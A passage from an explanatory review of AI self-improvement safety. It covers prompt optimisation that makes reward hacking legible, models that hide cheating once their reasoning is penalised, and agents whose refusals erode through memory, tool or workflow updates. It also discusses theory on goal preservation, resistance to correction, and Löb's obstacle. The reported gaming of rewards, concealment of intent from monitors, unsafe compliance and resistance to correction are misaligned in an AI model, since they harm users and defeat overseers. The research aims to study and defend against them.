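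For each case where a model had cheated, Biddulph and Carroll then had GPT-5 read either the optimised prompt or the trained model's reasoning and record whether the text clearly stated the cheat.

The difference between the prompts and the trained models' reasoning was largest in Word Chain. Among models that cheated often, the cheat was explicit in the prompt in 93 percent of cases when the optimiser had searched for cheats, but in the trained models' reasoning in only 1 percent. In Targeted Sycophancy, the cheat was explicit in the reasoning of the trained models that cheated most about 45 percent of the time, clearly less often than in the prompts. In Hinted MMLU, the cheat was explicit in 603 of the 632 prompts.

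Finding cheats in an optimiser's prompts is partly circular if the optimiser was told to look for them. In Hinted MMLU, the prompts described the cheat about as openly without that instruction. In the other two environments, only one run in nine learned to cheat often without it. In Word Chain, that run's prompts described the cheat 32 percent of the time, well above 1 percent, but a single run is weak evidence.

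The result also depends on which model judges the admission. When Claude Opus 5 replaced GPT-5 as the judge, the verdicts differed on 4.2 percent of the prompts and 18 percent of the reasoning samples. Biddulph and Carroll estimate that the 45 percent would rise to about 75 percent with Opus 5. Much of the reasoning is ambiguous because a model may write that a user is very trusting and then agree with the user, without connecting the two.

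This comparison may also favour prompts because a model can carry out these simple cheats without thinking them through, so they need not appear in its reasoning. For elaborate cheating on programming tasks, which requires reasoning, Biddulph and Carroll expect a prompt to be about as revealing as the reasoning, but not necessarily more so.

### What removing the instructions did

When a prompt states how to cheat, those instructions can be removed. Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro delete them and keep the rest of the prompt. In all three environments, the proxy reward fell, the true reward rose and the model cheated less. The fall in proxy reward is a good sign, since part of that reward had come from cheating. The averages for Word Chain show how much the improvement depended on knowing what to delete.

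| Word Chain prompts | True reward | Cheated |
|---|---|---|
| As optimised | 0.39 | 47% |
| Edited, with a description of the cheat | 0.49 | 25% |
| Edited, with only a general definition of cheating | 0.41 | 43% |

With the general definition, the editor left in instructions such as one to omit any critique. This instruction is a cheat only because every user in this environment asks for a critique. The editor did not know that, and without that context the instruction looks like a harmless formatting preference. In the other two environments, where the cheating is obvious from the prompt alone, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one.

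Some cheating remained even after well-informed edits to the prompt, sometimes because of instructions that never mentioned cheating. One edited prompt for Targeted Sycophancy still recommended jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", and the model continued to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. A prompt for Hinted MMLU described the model as a logic engine that interacts with a grading script, which made the model more likely to copy the script's answer.

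### Is text safer because people can read it?

The claim that text is safer combines the ideas that optimising text leads to less cheating and that people are more likely to notice the cheating that occurs. Biddulph and Carroll's results support the second idea much better than the first. Their best prompts made the model cheat nearly every time it could, but anyone who read those prompts could see why and delete the relevant lines. The prompts were also easy to shorten for review. In every environment, a prompt could be cut by more than half and still state the cheat and keep at least 95 percent of its reward.

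However, an optimised prompt shows only what the optimiser had to add. In an early version of Word Chain, the model rarely criticised its own work even before optimisation, so the optimiser did not need to add an instruction against it. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph, 2026) suggests that anyone using this method to look for flaws in a training environment may have to start with a model that does not already exploit them.

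Reading a prompt is also a poor way to predict its effects. In Wahi's loops, a reviewing model read each proposed revision before the system tried it. Six of the revisions it approved lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. A careful human reviewer might have done better. The search can be hard to follow even when it produces prompts in plain English. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues gave GEPA a defective starting prompt for school mathematics problems, and accuracy fell from 23.81 to 13.50 percent. They call the process a black box because nothing in it labels what each revision is meant to fix.

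The most serious objection is that a model's written reasoning may stop being informative once the score depends on it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) deliberately penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model went on cheating but hid its intent. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, which would have looked like a large improvement to anyone monitoring only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

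Both results concern reasoning and trained weights, so they may not carry over to optimised prompts. Biddulph does not expect an optimiser such as GEPA to write unreadable prompts unless someone trains it to. The Google case suggests that such training could happen by accident. Unreadable prompts may also emerge without training. If a loop rejects every prompt that openly describes a cheat, it will still keep honest prompts and those that produce the cheat indirectly, as the jargon did.

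The timing of the check therefore matters. Biddulph and Carroll edited their prompts after the search had finished, so the optimiser could not adapt to the editor. Wahi's reviewer worked inside the loop. When it rejected a revision, the optimiser received the objections and could try again, up to three times. A revision that passes on the third attempt may be better, as Wahi concedes, or it may only be better at satisfying the reviewer.

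## Does safety training survive a system's own updates?

An improvement loop can do harm even when its score is accurate, because it may weaken behaviour that the score does not measure, such as refusing dangerous requests. Developers train a model to refuse these requests before they release it, but an agent that keeps learning from coding tasks or customer ratings usually gets no credit for refusing. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls the result misevolution, meaning harmful change that arises from an agent's own routine self-improvement, without an attacker.

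They compared agents before and after updates to their weights, memory or workflow (the sequence of steps the scaffold follows). These are some of the results, in percent.

| What changed | System | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute Zero, from a 7-billion-weight base model | Safe answers to harmful requests | 64.0 | 59.5 |
| Weights | SEAgent, which operates a computer | Unsafe actions completed | 39.5 | 55.3 |
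| Memory | SE-Agent, which fixes software bugs | Refusals to write malware | 99.4 | 54.4 |
| Workflow | AFlow, which redesigns an agent's workflow | Refusals to write malware | 36.3 | 5.6 |

All four systems got better at the work they were meant to learn. The study also covers tools that agents write for themselves, but it has no comparable "before" figure for them.

### Retraining the weights

Absolute Zero, in which a model sets and solves its own programming puzzles, became less safe in all four versions tested. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell by 4.5 to 7.8 points. The drop was much larger on malware requests, where one 7-billion-parameter coding model's refusal rate fell from 31.3 to 0.6 percent. Shao and colleagues also repeated the self-training on two models for 200 steps, testing them every 10 steps. Safety declined gradually over the whole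 run, so a developer who compared each version only with the one before might never see an alarming drop.

Two of the four versions started from base models, which have not had the usual safety training. Even the safest starting model gave unsafe answers to nearly 30 percent of the HarmBench requests. The results are therefore good evidence that self-training makes weakly protected models less safe, but weaker evidence about models with thorough safety training.

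SEAgent practises using computer programs on tasks of increasing difficulty. After this training, it carried out the kind of harmful instructions that the original agent had refused, such as inserting a horrific picture into an ordinary video to startle viewers. It also completed unsafe actions on 71.4 percent of phishing-website tasks, up from 18.2 percent. Some of that rise probably comes from greater skill, since an agent that can't finish a task can look cautious until practice makes it more capable. In the example Shao and colleagues give, the original agent avoided the trap because it got stuck after clicking on a text box.

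### Memories of what earned approval

SE-Agent's loss of safety was far larger, although its weights never changed. Running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, it worked on 50 real software problems over three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. Shao and colleagues then put those notes into its context and asked it for 160 malicious programs. It refused 87 of the requests, down from 159 without the notes, and 33 of its answers counted as successful attacks, up from one.

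The notes may not account for the whole drop. The later prompt also added an instruction to use past successes to help complete the current task. Differences in set-up clearly affect refusal rates on this benchmark. Before any evolution, Qwen2.5-72B refused 36.3 percent of the requests in one of the study's experiments and 46.3 percent in another. That ten-point gap is still much smaller than the 45-point fall in SE-Agent's refusals.

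In another experiment, the researchers wrote the memories by hand. They made 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and users' ratings of them. The seven models tested behaved unsafely in 71.8 percent of cases on average when given these memories, and in none without them. In one run, the number of unsafe cases ranged from 14 of the 40 for GPT-5 to 39 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

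In the medical example, the agent's records listed a 99 percent success rate for reassuring people and 1 percent for sending them to an emergency room. One past user had gone to hospital with what turned out to be a panic attack and left a furious review. A new user then wrote that they had been shot in the chest. Gemini 2.5 Pro told them to rest, drink water and breathe deeply, citing the success rates. In the customer service example, a user asked only about the exchange policy. The agent refunded their latest order because refunds had a 99.5 percent success rate, compared with 2 percent for explaining the policy.

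This is reward hacking, with past ratings stored in memory as the proxy reward. But the records were deliberately extreme. The prompt also defined success as a satisfaction score of 90 or more, so the agents were following the goal they were given. When asked a similar question about a gunshot wound, Claude Sonnet 4 told the user to call emergency services immediately and dismissed the ratings as irrelevant to a real emergency.

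Ordinary use might not produce such lopsided records. To test this, Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that started with an empty memory and added to it as it worked. On ten test requests, its behaviour stayed stable until round 60 and then suddenly got much worse. According to the logs, it had just granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. One simulation with ten test requests cannot show how common this is, but it suggests that safety can fail abruptly as memory builds up, rather than gradually as it does with retraining.

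### Tools and workflows

To study self-made tools, the researchers gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and prompted the agent to write a reusable tool. The second was similar but called for more care. One agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient. Another agent wrote a tool that makes two folders match, then chose it to update a single settings file. Running it would have deleted every other file in the live system's settings folder.

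Across eight models, 65.5 percent of the second tasks ended unsafely. Sometimes the tool had a security flaw, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. However, no agent attempted the second task without a stored tool, so the figure doesn't separate the danger of reusing tools from models' ordinary tendency to write insecure code.

AFlow's loss came from a seemingly harmless step in the workflow its search settled on, which generates three answers to each request and has the model choose among them. In one example, the request was for malware, and two of the answers only pretended to contact the attacker's server, while the third really did. The model chose the third because it followed the request most completely. A step that picks the best of several answers will also pick the most capable malware unless the choice takes safety into account.

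### Forgetting or copying?

Shao and colleagues proposed several causes but tested only some of them. For retraining, they checked the puzzles and solutions that Absolute Zero had generated and found nothing harmful in them. They then trained the original 7-billion-weight coding model to imitate the correct solutions instead of using reinforcement learning. The model's share of safe answers fell from 70.5 to 52.25 percent, whereas reinforcement learning had lowered it to 63.5 percent. So harmless data can still erode safety, and the training method affects how much.

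Explanations for this are still guesses. One is that safety training is shallow and that optimising hard for another goal overwrites it. SEAgent's loss of caution has also been described as "catastrophic forgetting", but nobody traced what had changed inside either model.

Their explanation for the memory results, that agents rely too heavily on past successes, also began as a guess. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have since tested a version of it in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They let agents build up memories from harmless tasks only, then measured how often the agents carried out harmful tasks. As a control, they replaced the memories with extra system instructions of the same length. These are the percentages of harmful web tasks the agents carried out.

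| Model | No memory | With memory | Same length, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |

A longer context made almost no difference, so the content of the memories must be responsible. A record of completed tasks contains many examples of acting and none of declining to act. Agents became even less safe when they retrieved more memories at once, although each memory was harmless.

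Zhao and colleagues also read through the cases where a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most fitted this explanation, but in up to 17 percent of the cases on web tasks and 18 to 39 percent on household tasks, the memory had mainly fixed a formatting problem that used to stop the agent from finishing. As with SEAgent, part of the measured loss of safety came from the agent getting better at completing tasks.

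### Newer agents and broader tests

Most of the models in the original study are more than a year old, and several are small. Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven models on three safety benchmarks, using a different memory system, and safety got worse in all 21 cases. The size of the effect varied a lot. The share of harmful web tasks carried out rose from 17 to 23 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 62 to 76 percent for Qwen3-32B.

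Refusal is also a narrow measure of safety. The agent that told a gunshot victim to breathe deeply had not complied with any harmful request, and an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to everyday use, with agents that manage the email, calendar, health records and finances of a fictional person. Each agent first learns from ordinary tasks by editing its standing instructions, its memory procedures or its tools. The researchers then stop the updates and give the agent new tasks where what it learned no longer applies. They give the same tasks to a copy that never updated itself. One agent had written a tool that hid private details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default.

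Das and colleagues used an automated search to revise safety tests and find ones that the updated agent failed and its twin passed. With GPT 5.6 Luna, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5, the updated agents failed 316 of 720 tests and the twins failed none, but this contrast is misleading on its own because the search selected tests that produced it. Across every version of every test that the search tried, the updated agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32 percent) and the twins failed 833 (24 percent). Even these rates overstate the risk in normal use, because the search was looking for failures throughout. Kimi K2.5 also judged all the results, including its own. But the twins faced identical tasks, so the comparison is much better evidence of a causal effect than a before-and-after comparison with different prompts.

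Among the selected tests, agents that edited their tools failed most often, at 56 percent, compared with 39 percent for those that edited their standing instructions and 37 percent for those that edited their memory. The model can ignore a bad note, but it cannot ignore the code inside a tool.

Biased feedback makes a misleading memory more harmful. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions and tool tasks, giving them a memory seeded with misleading entries. Some also received simulated feedback that praised risky shortcuts and penalised caution. By the third round, about 88 percent of responses were unsafe with this feedback and 80 percent without it. On the questions, the memory clearly did damage. In the first round, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers 67 percent of the time with the memory and 27 percent without it. On the tool tasks, two models did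 about as badly without any memory, so those failures had some other cause.

### How much the remedies recovered

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for most of the problems they found. The table shows how far each remedy restored the agent's safety, in percent.

| Remedy | Measure | Before the update | After it | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further safety training on 1,000 examples (Absolute Zero) | Safe answers | 64.0 | 59.5 | 62.75 |
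| Reminder that memories are only for reference (SE-Agent) | Refusals to write malware | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| The same kind of reminder (hand-written memories) | Unsafe responses | 0 | 71.8 | 51.4 |
| Safety instruction when choosing an answer (AFlow) | Refusals to write malware | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |

None of them restored the original level. The reminder at least doesn't seem to hurt performance much, since SE-Agent still solved 60 percent of 50 software problems with it.

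The largest improvement was with tools that agents take from the internet. The researchers hid malicious code in eight popular software projects and asked models to package them as tools. Qwen3-235B refused 7.3 percent of the time. When prompted to check the project's safety first, it refused 69.0 percent of the time. All the projects were malicious, though, so an overcautious model would have scored just as well. For tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues recommend automatically scanning each tool before it enters the collection and having a second model review it at each reuse, but they did not test either measure.

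Changing the memory may work better than warning about it. When Xie and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a way to correct suspicious entries and search the web, its unsafe answers to questions fell from 67 to 19 percent in the first round, compared with 46 percent for a safety prompt alone. Zhao and colleagues added memories of refusing harmful tasks, which made the agents safer but also led them to refuse harmless requests.

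Das and colleagues monitored Kimi K2.5's reasoning. Their monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90 percent of the harmful outputs that came from altered instructions or memory, but only 55 percent of those from altered tools, where the reasoning can look harmless even when the tool's code causes harm.

### Improving without losing safety

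*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards improved models' reasoning without making them less safe. Absolute Zero uses the same kind of rewards but became less safe, so the method does not guarantee that safety is preserved. The findings may differ because the starting models were different or because Absolute Zero generates its own tasks. Both are consistent with the result that reinforcement learning reduces safety less than training models to imitate correct answers.

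A self-improvement loop can also optimise for safety. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) trains agents on their own unsafe attempts. After two rounds, all six sizes of Qwen3 did better on the combined tests of safety and usefulness, so the gain did not come from refusing everything. *SafeEvolve* (2026) applies a similar idea to the scaffold by evolving a safety prompt and a collection of skills together with the model.

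*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) protects the existing safety training. Before self-training begins, the method locates the small part of the network that produces refusals, between 1.2 and 1.8 percent of the features examined, and then penalises any update that changes how that part behaves. Safety stayed above 95 percent, while ability rose as much as in unrestricted training, where safety collapsed. However, the method locates this part only once. If a long enough run moved the decision to refuse to another part of the network, the penalty would no longer protect it, so refusals still need testing after each update.

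## Would a self-modifying agent keep its original goals?

The agents in the misevolution experiments lost some of their caution because no step in their improvement loops protected it. An older line of theory predicts that a more capable agent would instead examine each possible change to itself and reject any that altered its goals.

### The argument for goal preservation

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that a self-modifying agent would usually try to keep its original goals, because it would use those goals to judge any proposed change to them.

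1. An agent picks the actions that it expects to serve its goals best.
2. Changing itself is one possible action, and it affects everything the agent does afterwards.
3. The agent makes the choice now, so it uses the goals it has now.
4. A future self with different goals would usually do less for the present ones.
5. So the agent will usually reject a change to its goals, even if the changed self would be perfectly satisfied.

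A talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), gives the example of a book-loving agent that could acquire the goal of burning books, perhaps at an arsonist's suggestion. The agent makes the decision while it still loves books, so it counts each burned book as a loss, even though the changed agent would count it as a success.

The same reasoning gives an agent reason to work out what its goals are. Its designers may have left them implicit in a complicated algorithm. If later versions keep rewriting that algorithm, an edit meant only to make it run faster could change the goals without anyone noticing, so the agent needs to state them explicitly first.

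Omohundro allows three exceptions, which arise because the utility function physically exists somewhere, for example in a computer's memory.

- **It can refer to itself.** An agent might get utility for every second in which its stored utility function reads zero. It would then do best by changing the function to zero.
- **It takes up space.** An agent might delete parts that it never expects to use.
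- **Others can respond to it.** An agent might give itself a taste for costly revenge and let others know, which could deter attacks. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, mention a friendlier version, in which an agent changes its goals so that it always honours contracts and others become readier to deal with it.

The last exception is the most likely in practice, since many agents will have to bargain with people or other agents. The agent still judges by its present goals, but it can better achieve them by adopting different ones.

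### Three ways to judge a change

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned Omohundro's argument into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds only for agents that calculate the value of the future in a particular way.

In their model, every action has two parts. One affects the world, like a move in chess. The other sets the policy (the rule for choosing actions) or the utility function that the agent will use at the next step. The agent can make any such change at any time. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1. Later steps count for less, because utility k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

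To compare two actions, the agent has to predict its own later choices and score the results. There are three versions of this calculation:

- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its current utility function, but assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now, whatever it changes.
- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have by then.
- A *realistic* agent scores the future with its current utility function and predicts what its changed self would really do.

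Suppose a chess-playing agent values only winning and expects to win six of its next ten games. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every game the maximum score, whatever the result. If it made the change, it would have no reason to play well and would win only one game in ten. Without discounting, the three agents value the options as follows.

| Agent | Value of leaving the function alone | Value of replacing it | Choice |
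|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replace it |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Leave it alone |

The hedonistic agent replaces the function because its future self would rate all ten games as perfect. Everitt and colleagues prove that no policy can look better to such an agent than one that always makes this change. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options, so it could make the change for no reason. It could also damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its computer. Only the realistic agent takes into account the five wins it would lose by making the change.

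According to the main theorem, a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will keep acting optimally by its original utility function, even if it later changes its policy. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent adopted a policy that did worse, by the original function, in some situation it might meet. Keeping the old policy would then have had a higher expected value, so adopting the new one was not optimal.

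The theorem doesn't need a penalty on self-modification, so the agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. The theorem covers every optimal policy, while an earlier result by Bill Hibbard showed only that at least one optimal policy doesn't modify itself. Hibbard's result gives designers little reassurance because it holds even for ignorant agents.

### What the theorem leaves open

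The realistic agent is safe only in the sense that it keeps its original utility function. If the designers made a mistake in that function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. It lacks *corrigibility*, a willingness to accept correction. If the designers wanted the agent to learn its goals from people over time, it might modify itself to stop learning, because further learning would change the goals by which it judges the future. It might also remove its habit of trying unfamiliar actions, since experimenting usually lowers expected utility.

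The theorem does not rule out reward hacking either. If the chess agent's utility depends on the results the chess program reports, the agent could tamper with the program so that it always reports a win. The tampering would leave the utility function unchanged, and an agent using the realistic calculation would favour it.

### How small mistakes can grow

The theorem assumes that the agent always makes the best choice, which no real system does. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if its choices are only nearly optimal. They assume that the agent's expected utility, as counted at the start, falls short of the best possible by at most ε. By step t, the expected loss from then on, compared with going back to the original policy, can be as large as

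min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

The first term follows from discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as γ^(t−1) × δ at step 1, so an agent that tolerates a loss of ε at step 1 will also tolerate any δ up to ε/γ^(t−1) at step t. The second term caps the loss at 1/(1 − γ), the most utility that any agent could still earn.

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the worst-case loss grows tenfold about every 22 steps and reaches its ceiling of 10 after about 67.

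| Step | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 |

For example, the agent might accept a rewrite at step 1 that works perfectly for 66 steps and then makes the agent permanently useless. The 10 points it would lose from step 67 onwards count as slightly less than 0.01 at step 1, which is within its tolerance. An agent that cannot rewrite itself and stays within 0.01 of the best choice in every situation never loses more than 0.01.

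More patient agents deteriorate more slowly. With γ = 0.99, a tenfold rise takes about 229 steps, although the ceiling is then 100.

Whether this matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its designers also care very little about step 67, they have lost almost nothing by their own standards. But they may have added discounting only to make the calculation manageable, while caring about step 67 as much as step 1. In that case they could eventually lose nearly everything they wanted from the agent.

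### Why mistaken beliefs do not compound

Tětek and colleagues found no such growth in agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong beliefs. If the agent's probabilities can be off by up to ε, its loss is at most

2 / (1 − γ) − 2 / (1 − γ(1 − ε))

which is about 1.65 for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. That is a sizeable loss, but the limit is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. A utility function that is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step gives a constant limit of 0.2. (In these two cases ε measures a different kind of error, so the starting values are not directly comparable with the 0.01 in the table.)

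The difference comes from which changes the agent will accept. An agent that chooses perfectly rejects every rewrite that looks worse by its beliefs, so each later version, judged by those same beliefs, chooses at least as well as the first would have. A careless agent can adopt a version that is more careless than itself. The limit of ε applied to the original choice and does little to restrain what the later version does far in the future.

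In the model, self-modification changes the agent's policy but not its beliefs. Retraining language models can change both at once, so the reassuring half of the result may not apply to them.

The alarming half is a worst case. Some agents would do almost that badly, but Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical one would. Their model lets the agent make any change at any time, and it sets a strict limit on errors rather than treating them as random. It also omits all outside correction. In practice, someone who noticed the decline at step 30 could restore an earlier version if the agent allowed it.

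### Trusting a successor that is smarter

A realistic agent has to predict what its changed self would do. This is hard if the changed self is more intelligent, because an agent that could predict all of its changed self's choices would already be as intelligent. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, call reasoning under this limit *Vingean reflection*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

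The LessWrong page *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they could reasonably conclude that it was trying to win and would be good at it. A self-improving agent would need this sort of general knowledge about its successor.

The usual way of calculating expected utility requires an agent to work out the results of particular actions, so it does not let the agent reason about a successor's actions in general. In a paper that MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares therefore review research on agents that use formal proofs, because a single proof can cover all of a successor's actions without listing them. They think real agents are unlikely to rely on proofs alone, but consider proof-based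 agents the best formal model available.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Suppose an agent, the parent, acts only when it has proved from a set of axioms T that the action is safe. It tries to build a faster agent, the child, with the same axioms and the same rule. The parent runs into a problem in trusting the child, even though both follow the same rule.

1. The parent cannot list the child's future actions. It does know that the child will take only actions that T proves to be safe.
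2. To approve the child, the parent has to conclude that all those actions really are safe.
3. It therefore needs a general principle: if T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
4. The parent reasons from T, so T itself would have to prove this principle.
5. According to a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955, this is impossible unless T already proves that every possible action is safe.

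By Löb's theorem, a set of axioms T strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only when T can also prove S itself. If T proved this about every statement, and so proved that all its proofs were reliable, it would prove every statement, including the false ones.

The theorem's proof assumes that T proves "if T proves S, then S is true". It then uses a sentence L that refers to itself, where L is "If T proves L, then S is true."

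- Suppose T proves L. T can then also prove that it has a proof of L, and by applying what L states, it proves S.
- By the assumption, S is then true. So if T proves L, S is true.
- This is exactly what L states, and the reasoning so far used only T, so T has proved L.
- Since T proves L, S follows.

The parent could still check each of the child's proofs before the child acts, but this would waste much of the advantage of having a faster child. The parent could also give the child weaker axioms, since a strong system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. Each generation could then prove less than the one before, and eventually the axioms would be too weak to be useful.

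A successor may be safe even if the agent cannot prove it. An agent that insists on proof would therefore reject good successors, much as the Gödel machine has to ignore good rewrites that it cannot prove are good.

### Ways round the obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who described the obstacle in 2013, also found two technical ways past it. Each gives an endless sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of proving power. In one version, each agent trusts the next under a condition that holds for every generation, though the agents cannot prove that it holds for all of them. The drawback is that, in the standard example, the first agent proves that ordinary set theory contains a contradiction, which hardly any mathematician believes.

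Other researchers have changed the task or the logic. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that trusting a second agent's judgement is easier than giving it permission to act. A self-modifying program could use this by limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about self-referential sentences, and proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

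Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them, and revises them as the calculation continues. A parent could then be 99 percent confident in its child's reasoning without proving it sound. Everitt and colleagues say in their 2018 review that this theory avoids the obstacle for agents reasoning about improved versions of themselves.

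Relying on probabilities creates another problem, because small doubts add up over many generations. If each of 100 successors had an independent 1 percent chance of a harmful change, the chance of avoiding all such changes would be only 37 percent. Logical induction is also a theory of belief that doesn't tell an agent how to act, and the review mentions only a hope that it could support a theory of decisions.

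Some people think the obstacle matters less than this research suggests. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a LessWrong post, argues that whether a system's proofs are sound depends on how one interprets its symbols, a question outside the logic. People use formal reasoning successfully without first proving it sound. Programmers also often prove useful facts about particular programs, although no method can do so for every program.

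These replies are convincing for an agent willing to rely on evidence, as every working system described so far does. They don't help anyone who wants a guarantee covering an unlimited chain of successors.

### Could an outside checker guarantee it?

An independent program could check changes so that the agent would not have to verify them itself. But Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that if programs can run for any length of time, no automatic checker that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

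This is because an update could contain a copy of the gate and run it on itself. The update then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate's decision is wrong either way. Letting the gate choose randomly does not help, and hiding its code only makes such an update harder to find. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person.

Checking each self-modification before it takes effect can still provide a narrower guarantee. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a programming system that can rewrite the rules by which it runs programs. A small checker admits a change only if it comes with a machine-checked proof that everything the original system could compute still gives the same result. The checker allows a new rule under which the previously meaningless expression (2 3 4) means 2 × 3 × 4, because existing results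 such as 1 + 2 = 3 don't change. It rejects a rule that would double every numerical result. The system can also change the checker's criteria, but only if a second checker, one level up, admits the change. This method protects behaviour that someone can specify exactly, and "be helpful without doing harm" is much harder to specify than arithmetic.

Time limits also make the gate's task possible, but then the guarantee covers only what the agent does within the limit. In a construction by Moser and colleagues, an agent's results get steadily worse even though its goals don't change and it doesn't try to cheat. For example, an agent might solve all ten of its tasks, but too slowly to get credit for any of them. Each update makes it solve one more task quickly and stop solving another. After five updates, its score has risen from zero to five, but it can solve only five tasks instead of ten.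 A correct gate would approve every update. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

Testing the first successor thoroughly would not show whether later successors keep the original goals. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) constructs two agents with the same model, the same initial measurements and the same first update, which raises both from one solved task to two out of four. A later update lets one agent solve a third task, but no later update helps the other. The example is about ability rather than goals, but early tests could miss a later change of goals in the same way.

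### What if there is no utility function?

Most of these results concern agents that maximise an explicit utility function. Developers do not write one into a language model, so it is unclear how far the results apply to self-improving systems built from these models.

Omohundro argues that capable systems will come to act as if they had a utility function. He bases this on a theorem from economics that an agent can lose resources for nothing if it does not act as though it maximises expected utility. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles for ever, paying for each trip without ending up better off. Competitors would exploit such flaws, but a self-improving system could find and remove them first. On this view, it would end up with consistent preferences and then protect them.

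However, the argument assumes that the system already recognises these losses as losses and can correct them without changing what it values. Moreover, Everitt and colleagues note that, without self-modification, any policy is optimal for some utility function, namely one that assigns the highest utility to whatever the policy does. Such a function only describes present behaviour, so it gives no reason to expect that the system would defend that behaviour against an update.

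The opposite view is that powerful AI need not be a goal-driven agent. Everitt, Lea and Hutter report Eric Drexler's view that companies could automate AI research with a growing collection of specialised tools, none of which makes long-term plans or compares possible futures. Such a system could still improve quickly. They also report the worry that developers will have strong incentives to make the tools more general, and note that the collection might behave like an agent even if no single tool does.

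Today's improvement loops fit this second answer better. Neither AIDE² nor the Darwin Gödel Machine has a step that predicts how a changed agent would behave and compares that behaviour with current goals. They are closest to Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent, which is indifferent to changes that its calculation leaves out. This is consistent with the safety losses that Shao and colleagues measured.

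Self-modifying systems can drift in ways that the theory of utility functions does not describe. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) treats a self-modifying agent as a learner with five parts: the range of patterns it can represent, its learning algorithm, its rule for accepting edits, its memory and its source of reward. People can supply only a limited amount of corrective feedback. If the agent's edits keep widening the range of patterns it can represent, more and more behaviours will fit that feedback, including bad ones, and the feedback will stop guiding the agent in new situations. This can happen even to a system without stable goals.

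The goal-preservation argument requires a system to foresee the effects of a change and judge them by its present standards. Developers could test for this without finding a utility function. They could accurately describe two updates to the coding assistant and let it choose between them. One would make it fix more bugs but also write malware on request. If the assistant consistently gave up the higher score so that it would keep refusing to write malware, it would be behaving like the realistic agent. It might also reject a correction that its developers wanted to make, so they would need to test for that too.

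## What is the danger in optimisation without a limit?

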